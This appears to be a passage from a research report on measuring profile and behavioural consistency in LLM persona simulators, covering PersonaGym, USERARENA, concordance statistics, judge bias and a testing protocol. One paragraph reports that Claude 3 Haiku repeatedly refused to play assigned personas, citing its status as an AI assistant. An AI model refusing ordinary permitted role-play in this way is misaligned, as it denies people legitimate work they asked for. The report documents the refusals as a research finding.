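A two-sided score prevents a simulator from scoring well by exaggerating its profile, but it has weaknesses. It compares averages over a whole collection, so speakers who overstate their profiles can cancel out others who hardly express theirs. The people in PersonaChat were also acting out assigned profiles, so a simulator with a perfect score would resemble people playing a persona. And contradicting itself less often than people do is acceptable in some uses. For example, a teacher who needs a simulated patient with fixed symptoms has no reason to want human-like slips of memory.

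Records of real customers avoid the problem of role-play. *USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses 64,729 shopping sessions from 11,010 users of a large Asian online shop. Some of its tests put the simulator in a real shopper's position and check whether it makes the same next move. Others let it shop freely, then compare its session lengths, clicks and purchases with those of real shoppers. The paper also groups users by how active they had been, how readily they bought and how widely they browsed, and checks whether the simulator reproduces each group's behaviour. A simulator that turned everyone into the average shopper could do well on total sales and still fail this comparison.

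The benchmark also includes a controlled experiment in which the shop tried two recommendation systems on real customers. Researchers can run a simulator with the same two systems and compare its results with what the customers did. For a shop choosing between the systems, this comparison is more relevant than whether any single persona is believable.

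## Evaluation designs that measure both kinds of consistency

Comparing a simulated customer with real shoppers can show that it behaves wrongly, but usually not why. The persona may no longer describe its profile accurately, or it may describe the profile accurately but not follow it when shopping. These faults need different fixes, so a useful evaluation has to measure profile consistency and behavioural consistency separately.

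### What an average hides

Suppose a developer scores three simulators from 1 to 5 on each kind.

| Simulator | Profile consistency | Behavioural consistency | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| B | 1.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| C | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Simulator A produces nurses who say they are thrifty and then buy everything. B's nurses bargain well but get their own age and job wrong, and C's are mediocre at both. All three simulators have the same ordinary average. The harmonic mean, which Kim and colleagues used in PICON, penalises uneven scores and so separates C from the others, but A and B still tie. Reminding the persona of its traits before each decision might help A. It would probably do little for B, which needs a check of its claims against the profile.

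The same problem arises in an often-cited benchmark. Samuel, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *PersonaGym*, tested ten models on 200 short persona descriptions. For each persona, GPT-4o picked suitable settings from a list of 150, such as a wedding or a hiking trail, and wrote ten questions for each of five tasks:

- **Persona Consistency:** answer direct questions about the persona's attributes.
- **Expected Action:** choose what to do in a situation.
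- **Action Justification:** explain why the persona did something.
- **Linguistic Habits:** talk the way such a person would.
- **Toxicity Control:** respond to a provocative question without being offensive.

Two LLM judges scored each answer from 1 to 5, guided by a sample answer for each score. The overall PersonaScore is the average of the five task scores.

| Model | Persona Consistency | Expected Action | Action Justification | Linguistic Habits | Toxicity Control | PersonaScore |
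|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.67 | 4.20 | 4.51 | 4.10 | 4.96 | 4.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.77 | 4.43 | 4.55 | 3.97 | 4.74 | 4.49 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.12 | 3.87 | 3.96 | 3.77 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.47 | 4.28 | 2.47 | 3.04 | 4.94 | 3.64 |

All these models are old, but the table still shows what a composite score hides. GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B tied overall, but Llama did better at choosing actions and GPT-4.1 did better at avoiding offence, which is neither kind of consistency. For some personas, Toxicity Control even rewards inconsistent behaviour, because a simulated rude customer scores higher for being polite.

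Claude 3 Haiku came last of the ten models overall, largely because it kept refusing to play a role, often on the grounds that it was an AI assistant. It refused 2.6 times as often as the other nine models combined. It still beat GPT-4.1 on Expected Action, and its refusals probably raised its Toxicity Control score, since a refusal is rarely offensive.

*Beyond Recall* (2026) argues that a system can do well on PersonaGym by maintaining a persona's voice without predicting its decisions. That is a little harsh, because the Expected Action task does require a decision. But the judges check only whether the decision is plausible given a short persona description, and the question can name the trait that should determine it.

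A single score can help someone choosing between ten models, who needs a ranking that five task scores don't always provide. The average also varies less than the individual task scores. Llama 3 8B's task scores had standard deviations of 0.37 to 0.69, compared with 0.27 for its PersonaScore. This is an advantage if the tasks measure roughly the same thing, but Claude 3 Haiku's scores of 2.47 and 4.94 on two of the tasks clearly measure different things.

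Averaging also does not always bring the scores closer to human opinion. Samuel and colleagues had five people rate answers from three models. For two of the models, PersonaScore agreed with these ratings better than four of the five task scores did. For Llama 2 13B, it agreed less well than all five.

A developer who needs a ranking could set a minimum for each kind of consistency and rank only the simulators that reach both. A minimum of 3 would exclude A and B and leave C. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for AI agents that reports four results separately instead of combining them. One of the four is how recognisable and stable the simulated users are.

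### One trait measured two ways

Separate scores are useful only if they measure different things. A persona might score high on both thrift and politeness just because the model tends to rate itself highly. Campbell and Fiske (1959) addressed this problem in psychology with *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, which proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. The methods could be ratings by parents, peers and teachers, as in an example from Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

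The table applies the idea to a group of simulated customers, with invented correlations for two possible outcomes.

| Scores compared | What they share | Sound measures | Distorted measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrift in a questionnaire and thrift in a shop | Trait | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Politeness in a questionnaire and politeness in a shop | Trait | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Thrift and politeness, both in a questionnaire | Method | 0.25 | 0.70 |
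| Thrift and politeness, both in a shop | Method | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Thrift in a questionnaire and politeness in a shop | Neither | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Politeness in a questionnaire and thrift in a shop | Neither | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Measures of the same trait taken with different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits taken with the same method. The sound measures pass this test, but the distorted ones fail because self-reported thrift predicts politeness in the shop almost as well as it predicts thrifty shopping. The correlation of 0.50 between self-reported thrift and thrifty shopping would look impressive on its own, but most of it probably comes from a general tendency to score high or low on everything.

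Some traits really are correlated, which can make valid measures fail, so testers should pick traits that are largely unrelated.

Measures can also fail because two methods of scoring the same trait barely agree. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) scored the same traits with two methods of text analysis, and the average correlation between them was 0.06. The paper attributes this to the methods producing different absolute values, but correlation doesn't depend on absolute values, so the methods must also have ranked the texts differently. A persona built from one method's scores could follow its profile perfectly and still fail a test based on the other's.

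A model's answers can be inconsistent even between two question formats. Contreras gave 25 models both direct statements and multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies, and the average correlation between the two formats was −0.07.

### Using the persona's self-report as the reference

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, by Zhang, Tan and colleagues, applies this kind of test to simulated personas inferred from a single chat with an AI assistant, where nobody knows the real user's traits. The researchers used the persona's self-report as an "anchor" and measured how closely the persona's behaviour matched it.

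The self-report, 30 scenario choices and 18 free answers all produce scores for assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. Every scenario option has a preset score, so only the free answers need an LLM judge.

The study included personas from 200 chats and 75 well-known people and fictional characters. Visitors to a website had voted on the personalities of these 75, and their votes provide an outside rating to check the anchor against. Four models played each of the 75 from five kinds of profile.

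| Profile | Average length in tokens | Behaviour and self-report | Behaviour and outside ratings (range across models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and a list of traits | 364 | 0.92 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Name only | 29 | 0.85 | 0.56–0.75 |
| Encyclopaedia passages without the name | 11,683 | 0.81 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Description based on quotations | 590 | 0.81 | 0.53–0.61 |
| The quotations themselves | 2,325 | 0.74 | 0.47–0.55 |

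Stating the traits outright helped much more than adding text. The name alone also worked well, presumably because these people and characters appeared in the models' training data.

The profiles rank in nearly the same order in both columns of correlations, so the self-anchored method can help a developer choose between ways of writing a profile. It is much less informative about an individual persona. When Zhang, Tan and colleagues left out the two profiles that include the name, and used different behavioural tests for the two comparisons, the association between matching the self-report and matching the outside ratings was only 0.22. Each therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

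The correlations in the table compare six facets within one persona, which may inflate them. If most personas are more respectful than volatile, one persona's self-report will correlate even with another persona's behaviour. Comparing the 75 personas on one facet at a time avoids this. On average, the self-reports then correlated at 0.80 with the scenario choices and 0.71 with the free answers, which is still high.

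Agreement with the outside ratings, measured in the same way, was 0.62 for the self-reports, 0.57 for the scenario choices and 0.52 for the free answers. The self-report average combines very different results: agreement was 0.95 when the profile listed the traits, which mostly shows that the models can copy, and about 0.30 when the profile was based on quotations. The personas based on quotations often described themselves inaccurately and then behaved much as they had described.

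The researchers also checked whether each persona's behaviour fitted its own self-report better than any other persona's. Among 75 self-reports, the persona's own was the best match 15% of the time for scenario choices and 10% of the time for free answers, compared with 1.3% by chance. On average, though, about ten other personas' self-reports fitted the scenario choices better than the persona's own did, so the behaviour is only loosely specific to the persona.

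The method passed all of Campbell and Fiske's criteria in 68% of tests for the well-known personas, and in 75% and 63% for the two collections of chats. Among the well-known personas, the correlation between two different measures of the same trait was clearly above zero in 99% of tests, but it exceeded the correlation between different traits measured the same way in only 71%. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met this last criterion in every test. Creative imagination met it in only 18%, perhaps partly because it belongs to the same broad trait as intellectual curiosity. A developer could reasonably use the method to check whether a simulated customer is rude, but not whether the customer is imaginative.

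### Why the agreement is so high

These correlations are far stronger than the links that *The Personality Illusion* and Kocielnik and colleagues found between personality questionnaires and psychological tasks. Several differences in design could explain this.

The scenarios and the questionnaire cover the same narrow facets. A persona that rates itself as assertive must then choose between speaking up and keeping quiet, which matches the self-rating much more closely than a card game does. Averaging several answers into each facet score also makes behaviour more predictable. Famous characters also differ greatly from one another, whereas the main comparisons in the earlier studies used repeated runs of one model with small changes to its settings.

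The behaviour is also closer to self-description than the word "behaviour" suggests, because the free-answer prompts ask the persona to recount things it has done. A simulated nurse who tells a story about returning an overpriced kettle is still talking about herself rather than dealing with a salesperson. The experiment didn't vary these features one at a time, so it can't show how much each contributes.

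High agreement doesn't show that a persona resembles a real person, because the same model produces everything being compared. If the model has a stereotype of retired nurses, the persona's self-ratings, choices and stories can all follow that stereotype and therefore agree. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025), simulated people got related scores from a personality questionnaire and from an analysis of personality words. The paper cautiously interprets this as internal consistency within one model.

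When the model Hy3-preview received a written description of a user instead of the original chat, the agreement between self-report and behaviour rose from 0.74 to 0.88. Zhang, Tan and colleagues point out that the description may have raised the score by making the relevant information easier to use, or by dropping individual details and leaving a simpler character to play.

The method doesn't compare the self-report with the profile either. A simulated nurse whose profile calls her thrifty could describe herself as extravagant, spend freely and get an excellent score. Evaluators who have a written profile should also test the persona against it.

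### When a perfect correlation is not a perfect match

Suppose a persona rates itself 5, 4, 3, 2, 4 and 3 on the six facets, and its behaviour is scored 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 3.5 and 3. Each behaviour score is 1.5 plus half the self-rating, so Pearson's *r* is exactly 1.00. But the persona gives itself the highest possible score for assertiveness and is only fairly assertive in practice.

The **concordance correlation coefficient**, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, takes account of such differences:

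$$\rho_c = \frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $s_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two sets of scores, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages. For this persona, the averages are 3.5 and 3.25, so

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 \times 0.458}{0.917 + 0.229 + 0.0625} \approx 0.76$$

Most of the loss comes from the narrower range of the behaviour scores, because concordance would still be only 0.80 if the averages were equal. A large difference between the averages lowers concordance more. The earlier persona that rated itself 1, 2 and 3 but behaved at 3, 4 and 5 has a concordance of 0.25, despite its perfect correlation.

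The choice of measure affected the results of Zhang, Tan and colleagues. For free answers from one collection of chats, the average Pearson correlation with the self-report was 0.67, but the average concordance was 0.49. In the other collection, the two measures ranked the four profile types in unrelated orders.

Concordance assumes that a 4 means the same on both scales, so it will fall if the scenario designers were strict about which options earn a 5, even when the persona's behaviour matches its profile. Pearson's *r* is enough for a developer who needs the most assertive of ten customers, but one who needs a particular level of assertiveness should also report concordance, after checking the scales on people.

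### Judges that agree with the persona

An LLM judge may share a model's flattering view of itself. The possible case that Contreras found, in which self-ratings of responsiveness matched judges' ratings (0.53) better than people's (0.18), is odd because the judges and the people agreed with each other at 0.59. If one underlying quality explained all three sets of ratings, the correlation between self-ratings and human ratings should be at least

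$$0.53 \times 0.59 \approx 0.31$$

The lower figure suggests that the judges and the self-ratings share something that people don't see. Length and formatting don't seem to explain it, because the correlation between the judges' ratings and the self-ratings rose to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for both, along with exclamation marks. No judge rated models from its own developer.

But this is weak evidence of a general bias, because the shortfall from 0.31 could be chance and only one of the five qualities showed the pattern. For verbosity, the self-ratings agreed more closely with people's ratings than with the judges' ratings.

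Adding more judges doesn't remove a bias that they all share. Zhang, Tan and colleagues got nearly the same results with two other judges, so their results probably don't come from a quirk of one judge, but they could still reflect a bias the judges share. *PsyAgent* (2026) reran PersonaGym with a single outside judge and reversed the order of the rubric, but acknowledges that this doesn't eliminate the judge's bias.

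In the self-anchored study, the scenario choices needed no judge, yet on every facet they agreed with the self-reports more closely than the judged answers did. Judge bias is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the high correlations.

People still need to score a sample of the answers that automated judges score. In one PersonaGym example, three models played a 22-year-old writer from London describing an artwork. The automated judges gave the three answers 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0, while people gave them 2, 2 and 3 because the answers lacked the sophisticated language they expected from a writer.

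A program can sometimes measure style in place of a judge. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) specified how often each of eight simulated customers should hedge, use filler words or write in capitals, then counted how often each one did. They tested separately whether the customers differed from each other and whether they differed as specified. If the anxious customer and the angry one swapped styles, they would pass the first test and fail the second.

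### A combined protocol

The methods in this report can be combined into one protocol, but they come from different studies, so how well they work together is not yet known. Before running any tests, the tester should write down which facts, choices and changes of behaviour the profile implies.

| Step | Failure it detects | When a tester can omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile probes: ask about the facts and check claims made in conversation | Wrong or invented facts | Only the choices matter, and nothing depends on what the persona says about itself |
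| Unmentioned-trait tasks | The persona states a trait but doesn't act on it | The persona only has to supply fixed facts, for example to test a form |
| Matched branches | Treating everyone alike, giving in without a reason, or changing facts under pressure | There is no back-and-forth, as in a short survey |
| No-persona control | The model would have passed without the profile | The tester needs a certain behaviour and doesn't care what causes it |
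| Swapped-persona control | Behaviour or scoring so general that any profile fits | The test needs only one persona and makes no comparison between personas |
| Human baseline | Differences from real people | The results will support no claims about people |
| Repeated runs, with intervals clustered by persona | Lucky results and false precision | The tester is only looking for obvious faults in a first draft |
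| Joint pass/fail table | Few personas pass both checks, despite good separate averages | The use requires only one kind of consistency |

Kocielnik and colleagues recommend asking trait questions in a separate conversation because these questions can change the behaviour that follows. Questions about facts can come at the end of the shopping conversation, where they may reveal that the assistant has talked the persona into a mistake.

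For the **matched branches**, the tester could copy the nurse's conversation just after the assistant offers the extras. In the first copy the assistant accepts her refusal, in the second it keeps insisting, and in the third it offers installation for less than her plumber charges. She should be 62 and refuse the warranty in every copy, but accept the cheap installation. A pliable persona gives in to the insistent assistant, and a rigid one turns down the good offer. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) explains that the first copy is essential because giving in is a change, so the tester needs a baseline.

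They also recommend scoring style separately from substance. Their sceptical and earnest characters sounded completely different when a user asked how to respond to a friend's weak novel, but gave nearly the same advice. The profile did have some effect on substance when a colleague had taken credit for the user's work, as only the sceptical character suggested collecting evidence before going to the manager. These are only two examples, but they show how easily a judge could credit a persona with different behaviour because its voice is vivid, when its behaviour has hardly changed.

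The **no-persona control** repeats each task without the profile. In the **swapped-persona control**, the tester scores the nurse's purchases against other customers' profiles. If a spendthrift's profile fits her purchases as well as her own does, either the purchases reveal little about her or the scoring is too lenient. In a similar check, Konnelly and colleagues shuffled the persona labels, and their measure of how distinct the customers were fell to chance level.

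Another option is to hide the profile from the judge. In the benchmark by Zhang, Chao and colleagues, judges saw only a simulated user's messages and tried to identify which of five decision-making styles it had. They were right far more often than the 20% expected by chance. But a program controlled what these users disclosed and when they lost patience, so the result doesn't show that a prompt alone would make the styles this easy to tell apart.

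For a **human baseline**, real people do the same tasks under the same scoring, which also tests the tasks themselves. If only 60% of people who call themselves careful with money refuse the warranty, thrifty personas that always refuse it are more consistent than people. That may be fine for a software test, but a two-sided score like EVAL4SIM's would correctly count it as a difference from people.

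Repeated runs should test a persona in the format where it will be used. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) found that personas are more consistent in more structured tasks, so consistent survey answers don't guarantee consistent behaviour in conversation.

Several runs of one persona are also not independent evidence. Suppose 50 personas do a task ten times each and pass 60% of the 500 runs. If the correlation between two runs of the same persona is 0.5, the effective number of independent results is

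$$\frac{500}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.5} \approx 91$$

The 95% margin of error is then about 10 percentage points, whereas treating all 500 runs as independent would give about 4. Zhang, Tan and colleagues avoid this mistake by resampling whole personas, with all their results, when they calculate confidence intervals. Adding personas narrows the interval more than adding runs per persona does.

A **joint pass/fail table** requires running both checks on the same personas. In this invented example, two simulators each play 50 customers. For each simulator, 40 customers pass the profile check and 30 pass the behaviour check.

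| Result | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 30 | 20 |
| Pass the profile check only | 10 | 20 |
| Pass the behaviour check only | 0 | 10 |
| Fail both | 10 | 0 |

X provides 50% more usable customers than Y, but separate averages would hide this difference because both simulators score 80% and 60%. The remaining rows show that half of X's failures need work on both facts and behaviour, while each of Y's failures needs work on only one of them.
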